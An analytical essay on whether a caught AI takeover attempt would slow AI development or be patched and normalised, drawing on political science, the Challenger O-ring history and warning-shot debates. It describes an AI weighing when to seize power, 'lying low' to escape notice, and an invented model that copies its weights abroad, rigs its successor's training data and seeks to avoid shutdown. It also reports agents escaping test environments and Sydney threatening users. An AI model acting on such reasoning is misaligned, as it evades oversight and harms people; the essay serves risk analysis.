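# Whether a Caught AI Takeover Attempt Would Slow AI Development or Be Absorbed by the Race

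## What a caught takeover attempt is, and what could follow it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting power that their developers and society cannot take back. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) traces the worry back at least to Alan Turing in 1951. In the usual scenario, the takeover succeeds, but an attempt could also fail. An AI system might misjudge its strength and act too soon, and people might notice and stop it before it does large or irreversible harm. That would be a caught takeover attempt, or caught attempt for short. None is on record. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped their testing environment and attacked another company, as 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* recounts, but nobody has shown that they were seeking lasting power.

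Some people who expect dangerous AI hope that the first system to attempt a takeover will be a weak one, and that its failure will alarm everyone while there is still time to act. How much this would help depends largely on whether companies and governments then slow AI development or carry on as before. If engineers close the hole the system used, the company issues a statement and training continues, the next model will be more capable and work under roughly the same conditions, and its training data may include accounts of the first attempt. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for handling AI systems that operate outside human control, notes that very little work addresses what to do once a system is already doing so.

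### Why an AI might act too early

Take an AI system with a goal its developers did not intend, which it could serve better if it held power. It has to settle when to move. Call *p* its estimated chance of success if it acts now, and *q* its estimated chance if it waits for a better moment. Call *s* the probability that it is still running, with the same goal, when that moment comes. Score success as 1 and failure as 0, and let *r* be whatever the system expects to get out of the future if its developers replace it first. Acting now looks better whenever

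*p* > *s* × *q* + (1 − *s*) × *r*.

A premature attempt can therefore come from a *p* that is too high or from an *s* that is very low.

There is decent evidence that AI systems overestimate their abilities, though it comes from ordinary coding work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 software repairs and asked other copies of the same models whether each repair would work. The copies of GPT-5.2 Codex predicted success 73% of the time, against a true rate of 35%; for Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77% and 22%. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether such errors affect choices. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, with tasks picked so that the model had an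 even chance of being able to do each one. Every model overestimated its chances and chose roughly rationally given that estimate. A premature takeover attempt would need both the overestimate and the willingness to act on it. Some models learned from earlier contracts, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was turning down about half of them by the fifth offer, but a takeover attempt allows for few such practice rounds. However, both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration (the match between stated odds and actual results) could improve rapidly. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), it is still an open question whether AI systems are beginning to understand what they are capable of.

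Replacement affects *s*, the system's chance of lasting until a later attempt. Developers keep retraining and replacing their models, so a system with unusual goals may expect to lose either its goals or its place. If it gives itself a 5% chance of success now and a 60% chance later, but only a 5% chance of lasting until then, waiting is worth 3% and acting now looks better. A small change in these assumptions can reverse the result. If the system expects to get even 3% of what it wants after being replaced, waiting is worth almost 6%, so it waits. That 3% might come from a successor with similar goals or from a deal with people. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes that developers offer payment to AI systems that reveal hidden aims and help make later models safe. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports the reasoning behind such offers,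 which is that an AI with no cooperative option can only act uncooperatively.

An AI that judged its chances accurately would usually wait. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an AI that expects people to shut it down on discovery has to hold back until it has a workable plan. Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems nobody can fully trust, describes a fictional model in 2028 that would gladly seize power. It finds security holes in its own data centre, judges that none is worth the risk of exploiting, and never makes an attempt. Its more capable successor eventually brings about a takeover. Redwood elsewhere calls this strategy "lying low" and observes that it would make political will much harder to build, since nobody would have an attempt to point to.

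A premature takeover attempt is more likely when more AI systems might make one. Suppose a hundred systems each estimate how much computing power a takeover needs, and each acts once it has that much. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 20% of the true amount. The lowest estimate will typically be about two and a half standard deviations too low, so the first system to act will have about half the computing power it needs. With only three systems, the first to act will typically have about 83%. The smaller number is probably more realistic, because copies of a single model share its errors and few companies are frontier developers, meaning companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. A premature attempt is therefore plausible, but it would be a mistake to count on one.

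### Aim, stage and who knows

Three features define a caught attempt: what the system was trying to achieve, how far it got before people stopped it, and who knows about it. In an invented example, a company uses an AI model called Marlow to write most of the code for training its successor. An engineer investigating an odd network charge finds that Marlow has copied its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to rented servers abroad. Marlow has also altered the successor's training data so that the new model will take orders from Marlow. It wrote in its working notes that it wanted to reach a position from which the company could no longer switch it off. The staff shut down the servers, delete the copies and restore the data, and nobody is hurt.

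The first feature to vary is Marlow's aim. If the notes show that Marlow copied itself because the rented machines were faster and it had a deadline to meet, the company has suffered a serious security breach but not a takeover attempt, even though the network logs look identical. If the only aim recorded in the notes is avoiding a planned retraining, the case is borderline, because resisting one decision falls short of seeking lasting power. The aim is the hardest feature to establish because people have to infer it from records that the system itself may have written.

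An AI can also be caught at different stages. A plan in Marlow's notes, with no step towards carrying it out, is a worrying sign but not an attempt. A transfer blocked by the company's firewall is an attempt, and so is a copy that runs elsewhere for a week before police seize the servers. If the copies first cripple hospitals and many people die, the event is a disaster, which has different political effects. If the transfer failed only because the rented disk was full, the attempt is also a near-miss, meaning an event that could have become a disaster but didn't because of luck or a last safeguard. Near-misses don't require a hostile aim and are familiar in industries unrelated to AI.

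What happens next probably depends most on who knows about the attempt. If only the company knows, it can decide by itself how to respond. This is plausible given past incidents. *OpenAI model hacks into HuggingFace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME after the July 2026 break-in that models had escaped test environments before and that "we always try to patch them". If Marlow's developer tells the government in confidence, officials can press it to do more, but they may also see Marlow as a powerful tool that they would hate for only a rival state to have. Once newspapers report the attempt, voters, courts and competitors can also influence the response.

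This is why a caught attempt differs from a warning shot. A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that could convince people that a larger danger is real, and a caught attempt can do that only for people who hear of it and believe it. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* counts a warning shot as convincing only if more than half of policy-makers want to stop AI development. According to that page, a model that people catch clearly smuggling out its own weights would be an adequate warning, but a model that occasionally writes insecure code would not. Marlow belongs with the first example if people accept the notes as genuine. A company can pause, or a parliament can tighten a rule, with far less agreement than the page's standard requires.

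### The ladder of responses

The possible responses range from easy, local ones to difficult ones that many parties have to accept. The durations below are rough estimates of how long each decision could last under pressure to reverse it, and no caught attempt has tested them.

| Response | Who can decide it | How long it plausibly lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the fault | The developer, or the owner of a system that the AI broke into | Days or weeks of work; the repair holds until a model finds another way |
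| Withdraw the model | The developer, or a regulator with the legal power | Weeks to months, until a corrected version or a successor is ready |
| Pause one company's training | Its executives or board, or a government with the legal power | Weeks to a few months |
| Pause the industry | All the leading developers together, or a government that can bind them | Months; longer only if each can see that the others have stopped |
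| Pass binding law | Legislatures, with regulators and courts to apply it | Years, after months or years of drafting |
| Agree limits between states | The governments of the countries where leading developers work | Years or longer if each side can check on the other, much less if it cannot |

Almost any response includes patching, which means repairing the specific fault that an incident exposed while leaving the wider activity unchanged. After the July 2026 attack, the victim, Hugging Face, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had revoked the affected credentials, tightened controls on its computing clusters and sped up its alerts. These are sensible measures, but they don't affect how fast anyone trains AI. Withdrawing a model goes further, but it can fail to remove the model from where it did the harm. Marlow did its damage inside the company, and withdrawing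 it only from customers would leave it working there.

A pause is a stop to some or all training, internal use or release of AI models, with or without an end date. For example, a company might suspend reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and developers reward good results, while it keeps collecting data and building its next data centre. Such pauses are short because of race pressure, the incentive to keep going when a rival company or state would gain from one's delay. Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction* describes how organisations feel compelled to deploy risky AI once others do, and how nations may put speed ahead of safety when they fear losing a strategic advantage. An industry pause within one country relieves the pressure between its companies, but only an agreement between states can relieve the pressure from abroad.

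*The AGI awakeness valley of doom* describes two ways to reach the top of the ladder of responses. In one, public anger at many different harms builds a coalition that gets regulation passed. In the other, the United States government comes to see AI as a threat to human survival, and a treaty with China becomes a respectable proposal. A caught takeover attempt could contribute to either. But a response's position on the ladder is a poor guide to how much it would slow AI development. For example, a law requiring companies to report incidents is binding, but they could comply fully without delaying the training of any model.

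### Slowdown and absorption

A caught attempt therefore slows AI development if capability reaches a given level measurably later than it would have without the attempt. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains without stopping them so that safety work can keep up, counts if it produces such a delay. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the attempt, so in practice one has to extend the earlier trend and see whether new models fall below it. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every four months. A three-month halt that nobody makes up for leaves the measure about 40% below trend, which would be noticeable. A two-week halt leaves it about 8% below, which could easily be too small to distinguish from the noise between one test and the next.

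If only the leading developer halts, the frontier is delayed by the length of the halt or the size of the developer's lead, whichever is smaller. For example, if the leader stops for six months and its nearest rival is two months behind and keeps its speed, the rival reaches the next level two months later than the leader would have.

Absorption means that people patch the problem, explain the incident and grow used to it, while development keeps its pace. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* uses the phrase "frog boiling" for the gradual kind, where each event is only slightly worse than the last. *The Lemoine Effect*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes another route, named after Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer ridiculed for claiming that a chatbot was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises an alarm too early, and others rightly dismiss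 it. They may then dismiss the same alarm out of habit when there are better grounds for it. Absorption does not require a cover-up, and it can happen despite public anger and parliamentary hearings, as long as the models keep improving on schedule.

A short pause in training could slow AI development or be absorbed by the race. Suppose Marlow's developer stops training for a month. If it closes the hole, keeps its researchers working on better methods, and then runs the delayed training on more chips, it could be back on schedule by the end of the year, in which case the race has absorbed the attempt. But the pause could also lead to a longer slowdown if legislators use the month to write a rule, two rivals decide to stop as well, or the developer finds a fault that takes a year to fix. Nobody can tell which will happen on the day the company announces the pause, but the terms for resuming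 give some indication. Absorption is more likely if the company picks the end date itself, and a substantial delay is more likely if training can resume only when an outside body accepts the evidence of safety.

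## The case that a caught attempt would bring a slowdown

People who expect a caught takeover attempt to slow AI development start from the main excuse for not slowing it now, which is that nobody has seen an AI system try to seize power. A caught attempt would remove that excuse. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. People who treated takeover as a theoretical risk now have a real case in front of them.
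2. Developers' staff, customers, insurers and officials no longer have a reason to wait for better evidence.
3. Politicians gain more by acting than by standing aside.
4. Rival companies and states fear that their own systems could do the same, so they slow down as well instead of using the delay to get ahead.

*Preparing for a warning shot* says that early writers on AI safety often assumed AI would go from seeming fine to being out of control too quickly for a useful warning, such as a caught takeover attempt. It argues that this assumption is weaker today, partly because current models are very good at some tasks and poor at others. A model like that could plausibly try to seize power and bungle the attempt.

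### From prediction to observation

People can accept an argument for years without acting on it. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is a first-person account by someone who had long found the case for extinction risk intellectually convincing but did little about it because it didn't feel real. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face changed that, even though nobody has shown that the agents were seeking lasting power. The post is weak evidence about sceptics because it describes one person who already half agreed. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives the larger example of the many people who changed their minds in February 2020 as evidence about the new pandemic piled up.

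Charbel-Raphaël (2024), in *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction from AI?*, asked which events would be clear enough to have this effect. In a reply, the AI safety researcher Peter Barnett said the model would have to get around security measures in a way that makes sense only if it has aims its developers did not intend and is trying to escape. For example, he suggested, staff might find that the model has copied its own weights to a place where they shouldn't be, or decode messages in which it tells a compromised employee what weakness to plant in the company's code. Either would also show impressive technical skills. A model that discusses escape plans after heavy prompting would not meet his standard. Barnett also worried that a model capable of a convincing attempt might already have caused a catastrophe some other way.

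People have already argued over whether one result comes close to a caught takeover attempt. In an artificial test by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Claude sometimes tried to steal its own weights when it had an easy opportunity. One participant in the same discussion complained that nobody seemed to care. Another answered that the test was contrived, because the scenario cast Anthropic as the wrongdoer and made escape unrealistically easy, and that sophisticated attempts across many ordinary situations would be much more convincing. That fairly explains why laboratory results have changed so little, but it also means that a real attempt would have to be quite blatant to bring a slowdown.

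Charbel-Raphaël cites a forecasting study in which sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, but said they would raise it to 1% if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. No other question explained more of their disagreement with people who were worried. Even after this large, tenfold increase, someone who puts the risk at 1% may see no need to stop. An actual attempt would presumably move sceptics further than the discovery of an ability, but the study's figures don't show how much further.

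### Who would stop waiting

Suppose newspapers report that Marlow, an invented model, copied itself to rented servers and tampered with its successor. The engineers building that successor may already have had private doubts. In a survey that Grace cites, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5–10% chance that AI would destroy humanity. She says that people with such beliefs often haven't acted on them, and that it isn't hard to help them organise. After Marlow, an engineer who refused to start the next training run could cite the network logs as evidence instead of relying on a philosophical argument.

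A bank that lets Marlow work inside its network would want to know whether its own copy could do the same, and it could withhold payment until it found out. The bank's insurer could refuse to cover losses that AI agents cause, or require an outside inspection first. An official who had put off inspections for lack of evidence would now have that evidence. Researchers who study untrusted AI systems have argued that catching one in the act would make developers far more likely to shut it down. All of this is plausible, but nobody has seen how these groups react to a caught attempt. Each of them could also accept the developer's assurance that it has fixed the problem.

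Grace guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies that the danger is a massive problem worth prioritising would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she admits she has little evidence. That would be a stronger reaction than embarrassment over an incident.

A caught attempt would make a slowdown easier for politicians to defend than inaction. Anyone who proposes slowing AI before then has to justify definite losses today to prevent a harm that may never come. Once an attempt has been caught, a minister who blocks new rules has to consider how to explain that decision if a second attempt succeeds. Public worry about AI would add to the pressure.

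Grace argues that legislators could slow AI development even if, as critics often say, they don't understand AI well enough to regulate it, because badly designed rules slow things down all the time, usually by accident. This seems right for rules that affect training or the supply of computing power, but it is less convincing for rules about labels or paperwork.

### When sudden events change the law

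Political scientists' standard account of how a single event can move legislators comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policy*. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises it as dividing policy-making into three streams. The problem stream consists of the issues competing for attention, the policy stream consists of the solutions on offer, and the politics stream covers which parties hold power, what interest groups want and what elected officials take the public mood to be.

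The streams mostly run independently, and a proposal has its best chance when they meet in what Kingdon called a policy window. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a crisis or accident can open a window, and so can "policy entrepreneurs", people who look for chances to get their issue onto the agenda. But Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) warn that most windows close before anyone uses them, because attention suddenly shifts to another problem.

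A caught attempt would give policymakers a problem to respond to, and many proposals for responding already exist. Grace's 2022 list includes restricting the supply of computing power and agreeing in advance on situations in which developers would pause. The politics is harder to predict because it depends on who is in office and what else they are dealing with at the time.

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that pushes a problem up the agenda. Thomas Birkland later made the idea precise enough to test. In his definition, which DeLeo and colleagues quote, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, causes harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and the harm falls on an identifiable place or community. Policy-makers and the public also learn of it at virtually the same time.

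A caught attempt fits most of this definition. It would be sudden and rare, and Birkland's wording includes events that only reveal a future danger. Whether it would threaten an identifiable community is less clear, since everyone is a potential victim. If the developer kept the attempt quiet, or told only the government, it would fail the last condition.

Birkland's *After Disaster* uses earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as test cases. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) reports that most focusing events change which issues dominate their policy area. They can also mobilize interest groups, some of which try to expand the issue while others try to contain it. After a caught attempt, AI companies would probably try to contain the issue.

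Attention only sometimes leads to new laws. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed how the country prevents and responds to spills. School shootings also get much attention but seldom change policy. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to existing divisions over the issue, which lead each side to flood the debate with its own account of the problem. They add that even a new law may do little more than send extra money to existing programmes.

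Severity also matters. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare list damage and deaths among the factors in Birkland's model of attention, along with media coverage, the scope of the disaster, how many people speak up and their attitudes to existing policy. Birkland (2009) writes that mass-casualty attacks and disasters create pressure to "do something". A caught attempt kills few people or none, so it would lack much of what gave the Exxon Valdez spill and the September 11 attacks their political force. This is probably the biggest weakness in using the political science to support hopes of a slowdown.

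Earlier incidents could partly make up for the lack of victims. Research that DeLeo and colleagues cite finds that policy windows tend to open as experience with a problem accumulates, rather than after one-off events. A caught attempt that followed several break-ins by AI agents would therefore be more likely to open one than an attempt without precedent. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) credits high-profile AI incidents with driving policy shifts such as a law on AI in job interviews and a Californian law that requires bots to identify themselves. However, these rules govern particular uses of AI, not the training of new models.

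### Why rivals might slow down too

The last step is the hardest to defend, because a rival could treat the attempt as a chance to catch up. Grace argues that "race" is a poor description if AI is dangerous enough. In an ordinary arms race, each side does better by building weapons whatever the other does. If building the technology would kill everyone, a side gains nothing by building it first, even if its rival is reckless. Between these extremes, it can be best to do whatever the other side does, so two rivals who each expect restraint would both hold back. A caught attempt might raise governments' estimate of the danger and so move them away from the arms-race view.

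Grace also thinks that restraint doesn't always need a treaty. Her example is that hardly anyone eats sand, though nobody negotiated an agreement against it. If building a certain kind of AI is bad for whoever builds it, good information could do much to discourage it. She expects all rational governments to fear losing power to AI systems that seek it, so they might adopt similar rules separately. She also argues that if the United States would slow down but for its fear of China, as is often argued, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

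Grace supports this with a list of valuable technologies that she thinks people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering and genetically modified food. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of humans, even without an explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people tend to think.

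Grace's list is good evidence against the claim that people always build whatever is profitable. It is much weaker evidence about how often they hold back, because Grace collected cases of restraint and did not count the technologies that went ahead despite similar worries. The technologies on the list also differ from AI. A vaccine maker earns nothing from a vaccine until a regulator approves it, whereas an AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately. Human cloning never had a large industry whose customers and investors would have been disappointed by a halt.

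Even so, a modest delay could matter. Grace points out that public opinion can shift a lot in a year, so a one-year delay might also create a decent chance of extending it. On this view, the first pause after a caught attempt doesn't have to be long enough to solve the problem, provided that people use it to secure another.

### What has to be true

The whole argument works only if people believe the attempt happened, see it as more than a bug, and conclude that rival systems share the danger. If each condition had a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all three would hold about a third of the time. A pause at a single company requires less, because its leaders only have to be convinced about their own model.

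Outsiders might not believe that a takeover attempt had happened, because most of the evidence would be on the developer's computers. They would have to get access to the records or trust a company with a strong interest in how the incident is described. Some would suspect the company of exaggerating to make its model look powerful.

Even people who accept the facts may not find them alarming. Another participant in the discussion of Charbel-Raphaël's post predicted that national security officials might see a model copying its weights as an oddity that the company noticed and fixed. An AI that designed a new weapon or broke into critical infrastructure would worry them more, but it would be weaker evidence about whether AI systems have dangerous aims of their own. The staff's success in stopping the attempt is also some evidence that the safeguards work.

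Whether rivals feel threatened by a caught attempt depends on what they think caused it. Suppose a rival developer thinks there is a 10% chance that current training methods tend to produce models that seek power. If they do, it expects a 30% chance of a caught attempt within a year; if they don't, it expects a 1% chance of a freak case. After a caught attempt, it should raise its 10% to about 77%. But if it thinks the developer responsible was so careless that a caught attempt there had a 10% chance even with generally sound methods, it should raise its estimate to only 25%, and it may well decide to be more careful than its competitor and carry on.

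## The case that it would be patched and the race would continue

People who expect the race to absorb a caught attempt don't have to assume that anyone behaves stupidly or dishonestly. In the strongest version of their argument, every step is a fairly sensible reaction to the one before:

1. The developer finds the fault that the AI system used and fixes it.
2. Managers, customers and officials take the fix as proof that the developer is in control.
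3. The next event is slightly worse, but people compare it with the last one, so it takes more to alarm them.
4. Anyone who still wants to stop has to win an argument against people with money, staff and a rival to point to.

After Marlow, the invented model, copies itself to rented servers, its developer blocks that kind of transfer, and tests confirm that the block works. Engineers can show their managers exactly what they changed, but they can't show as clearly that the next model won't try to escape. Experiments also suggest that people often read a near-miss as a sign of safety.

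The third step can hide a large change. Suppose people react strongly only to an event at least 50% more serious than the worst one they have got used to, and each new event is 40% more serious than the last. They never react strongly, even though the fifth event is nearly four times as serious as the first. They would have reacted strongly to the fifth event if it had come straight after the first.

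A company that had promised to stop if its tests revealed a danger could still go through all four steps. It may have made the promise because it expected any stop to last only until it fixed the problem.

### How Sydney became a joke

The first two steps have a small precedent. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened to kill users or report them to the police. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern recalls that Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, treated this as an easily patched bug. People soon got used to Sydney, set its outbursts to music and shared them as memes. In August 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY".

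The patches didn't get rid of the Sydney character. Users reported similar personas in later models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that hadn't had the usual final tuning. Gwern suspects these models learned it from the many accounts of Sydney online.

According to Gwern, a warning shot is a conclusion people draw from an event, so they can always draw a different one. Someone who promises to worry about AI deception after a warning shot is waiting for an event in which, by definition, nothing very bad happens. An AI that tries something and fails will usually look incompetent, perhaps even adorable, like a small child who threatens to kill you. Adults can laugh at the child because almost all children grow up to be decent people, but nobody has comparable grounds for confidence about AI systems.

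However, people were mostly right to laugh at Sydney. It couldn't carry out its threats, as Gwern grants, and it makes sense to worry more about a system that can. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how people would react to a model that had copied itself abroad. It is better evidence that public concern can fade after a patch even if nobody has dealt with the cause. Some people would also laugh at a caught attempt, because the model must have made a mistake or met a defence it couldn't beat.

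### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

There is much better evidence for the third step, though it comes from spaceflight. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, and all seven people on board died. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decisions that led up to the accident in a 1996 book. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the book popularised the term "normalization of deviance", the process by which an organisation comes to treat repeated warning signs as acceptable because nothing has yet gone badly wrong.

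The shuttle's booster rockets consisted of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. In 1977, a test showed that the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, but Thiokol doubted that the opening would cause significant problems. Once the shuttle was flying, some rings came back damaged.

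| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What NASA then accepted |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Further flights; the damage didn't come up at the top-level review before the next one |
| February 1984 | Two primary rings had eroded | Some erosion, because the calculated maximum was 0.090 inches and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory |
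| January 1985 | Gas had got past primary rings, and a backup ring showed the effects of heat for the first time | The chance of a repeat, which Thiokol called "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches; its backup had lost 0.032 inches | Further flights under a formal launch constraint, which the booster manager waived each time |

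The erosion in April 1985 was almost twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, told the Commission that the calculation applied only to a ring that had sealed. He thought the leak check before launch had missed a faulty ring because putty in the joint had masked the leak. Running the check at a higher pressure would solve that, but it also blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure for the nozzle joints in two stages, the share of flights with ring problems there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Both organisations knew that such holes could cause erosion, but they used the higher pressure anyway to make sure that each joint really passed its check.

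Mulloy waived the launch constraint for six flights, all of which came back safely, and then for Challenger. The joint temperature on the morning of Challenger's launch was 31°F, and the lowest at any earlier launch had been 53°F. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says that Thiokol's engineers had warned the night before that the cold could freeze the rings and cause a disaster. Thiokol executives and Marshall's project managers rejected a delay.

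Vaughan explains in *System Effects* why continuing to fly made sense to the people involved. The signals were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage often followed a bad one and suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some were weak, because a result outside the accepted range seemed to come from freak circumstances. Eventually damage was so common that engineers took it as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. Each time, reviewers compared the new damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the standard kept slipping without anyone deciding to lower it. Vaughan told *Astronomy* that problems and fixes followed one another until accepting the failure was "normal and routine".

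The Commission put much of the blame on managers who had failed to pass bad news upwards. Vaughan thinks everyone at NASA knew about the damage, and the problem was how the organisation judged the risk. Later events support her view. After Challenger, NASA moved or retired the managers responsible and created a new safety office, but without the direct authority the Commission had recommended. Seventeen years later it lost the shuttle Columbia to falling foam, another problem it had seen on many flights and come to accept.

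An AI company could slip in the same way. If its staff catch the first takeover attempt after a week and the second after an hour, the second will look like progress, even if the second model was much more capable. Outside inspectors might not notice, particularly if they depend on the company for their information, as NASA's safety staff did.

But Vaughan also points out that NASA always stopped flying to fix problems it saw as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. Normalization takes repeated signals that people can explain away. A blatant first takeover attempt might be more like the cracked duct, in which case the company would stop until it had a repair. The O-ring case is probably a better guide to how people would treat the third or fourth attempt, or the lesser misbehaviour before the first.

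### Money, staff and a rival

Fourth, a developer that pauses still has to pay for its chips and researchers, and its customers may start to look elsewhere. These costs are easy to budget for, but nobody can say how much the pause has reduced the risk of a takeover. Managers who want to resume may also sincerely believe that stopping would make the world less safe, if they think their company is more careful than its competitors.

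After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in summer 2026, Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* argued that many other models could have done the same, and that a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI performed about as well as its American competitors. This could be a reason for everyone to slow down, but it also gives OpenAI a reason not to stop alone. Whether developers slow down or keep racing depends on how much each side fears its own systems, a question that formal race models address.

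Around the same time, more than 50 companies signed an open letter arguing that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are essential to American leadership, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Less than two months after the attack, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a debate inside the company at that point over how far and how fast the race could safely go. The release shows that a company can launch a major model while its staff have serious doubts. It doesn't prove that the attack had no effect, since nobody outside OpenAI knows when the model would otherwise have come out.

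Nate Soares's *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) argues that governments have already failed an easier test. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI. He had suggested treating the COVID-19 pandemic as a practice run. If tens of millions of deaths didn't lead the world to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, he thought the world wouldn't manage to coordinate on AI. By 2022 there was nothing close to a global ban, even though the commercial interests behind the research are tiny and much of the money comes from governments. AI has enormous economic forces behind it, and the argument that it will cause a catastrophe is more abstract.

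Several people who replied to Soares were less gloomy. One pointed to the strong government response to the September 11 attacks, and another said he was relying too heavily on a single example, the pandemic. The pandemic is also an awkward example because nobody has established that the virus came from a laboratory. A supporter of gain-of-function research could reasonably deny that the research was involved, but AI developers couldn't say the same about AI after a caught takeover attempt.

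### Eight criteria for a warning shot

A framework posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, written from MIRI's position, sets out what an event would need in order to produce effective action against superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). There are eight criteria:

- Likely: the event is plausible on current understanding.
- Timely: it happens while there is still time for an effective response.
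- Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
- Sudden: it unfolds quickly enough for society to experience it as a single moment.
- Unexpected: it goes well beyond what the audience had thought plausible, so they have to reconsider their beliefs.
- Attributed to AI: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not that is true.
- Backlash: it makes people hostile to further AI development instead of enthusiastic about it.
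- Response available: a well-formed policy exists, with advocates in a position to promote it.

The writers graded three groups of events on the first seven criteria and left out the eighth because it depends little on the event.

A pandemic caused with the help of AI would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but people might never find out that AI was involved. The developer might have deleted the relevant conversations or might prefer to hide them. The crisis could also use up the time left for regulating AI. A backlash against AI would be unlikely because governments would want its help to fight the pandemic and prepare for the next one.

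Military uses of AI are the least likely to provoke a backlash. The American military's Maven Smart System, which uses AI to process battlefield data, has an estimated 80,000 users, but it spread gradually and much of its use is secret. Footage of an armed robot confronting a person would be far more striking, but viewers might blame the manufacturer or the police. The public might also want more robots, since Ukraine's General Staff credits them with cutting casualties by up to 30%. AI might also write software that lets one drone defeat ten others, and generals who saw this would probably want to buy it.

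A cyberattack on critical infrastructure is likely, and investigators could often trace it to AI. The impression it makes depends more on how much it disrupts people's lives than on how technically skilled it is. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, is famous because it caused petrol queues and panic buying, although the attackers never touched the pipeline's controls. Attacks that cut off electricity in Ukraine made little lasting impression outside the security community. After years of such attacks, another might not surprise anyone, and the most likely reaction is a demand for AI to defend against them.

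The writers conclude that there may well be no warning shot that produces an appropriate response, so nobody should wait for one. They reach this conclusion partly because they are looking for restraints strong enough to matter for human survival. A six-month delay could slow AI development without meeting that standard. The criteria may also be too strict. Another reply to Soares noted that governments acted on the Y2K computer bug and on tracking asteroids without needing a visceral disaster first. But those programmes didn't require a profitable industry to stop what it was doing.

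### How a caught attempt would score

The framework does not cover rogue AI, which is left for later work, so the grades here are an independent application of its criteria. The grades are for a case like Marlow's, in which the staff stop the model before anyone is hurt and the news becomes public.

A caught attempt is plausible but far from certain, since a system that judges its chances well would wait until it was likely to succeed. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence wouldn't make a clumsy mistake, so any warning would almost certainly come from a much less capable system.

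If people can stop an AI system that attempts a takeover, they probably have some time left. It may be enough for a company to pause, but it may not be enough to pass a law. If capability doubles every four months and legislation takes two years, capability will have doubled six times by the time the law passes.

A caught attempt probably wouldn't be visceral. The evidence would be network logs and a model's working notes, and nobody would lose power. A sentence in which Marlow plans to put itself beyond human control might frighten people who read it, but petrol queues affected people who had never read about computer security. *Warning shots* (2026) offers some hope, arguing that people do care about the danger but aren't paying attention or don't understand it, so even a milder event such as the Hugging Face attack can move opinion.

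A first takeover attempt would be sudden, though less so if it followed a series of break-ins by AI agents. In the framework, such a series is a problem because people get used to each step. Political science research on policy windows suggests the opposite, that experience with a problem makes legislators more willing to act. Both could be right, because repeated incidents may build support for a law if people see them as one growing problem, but dull their alarm if they see them as separate bugs.

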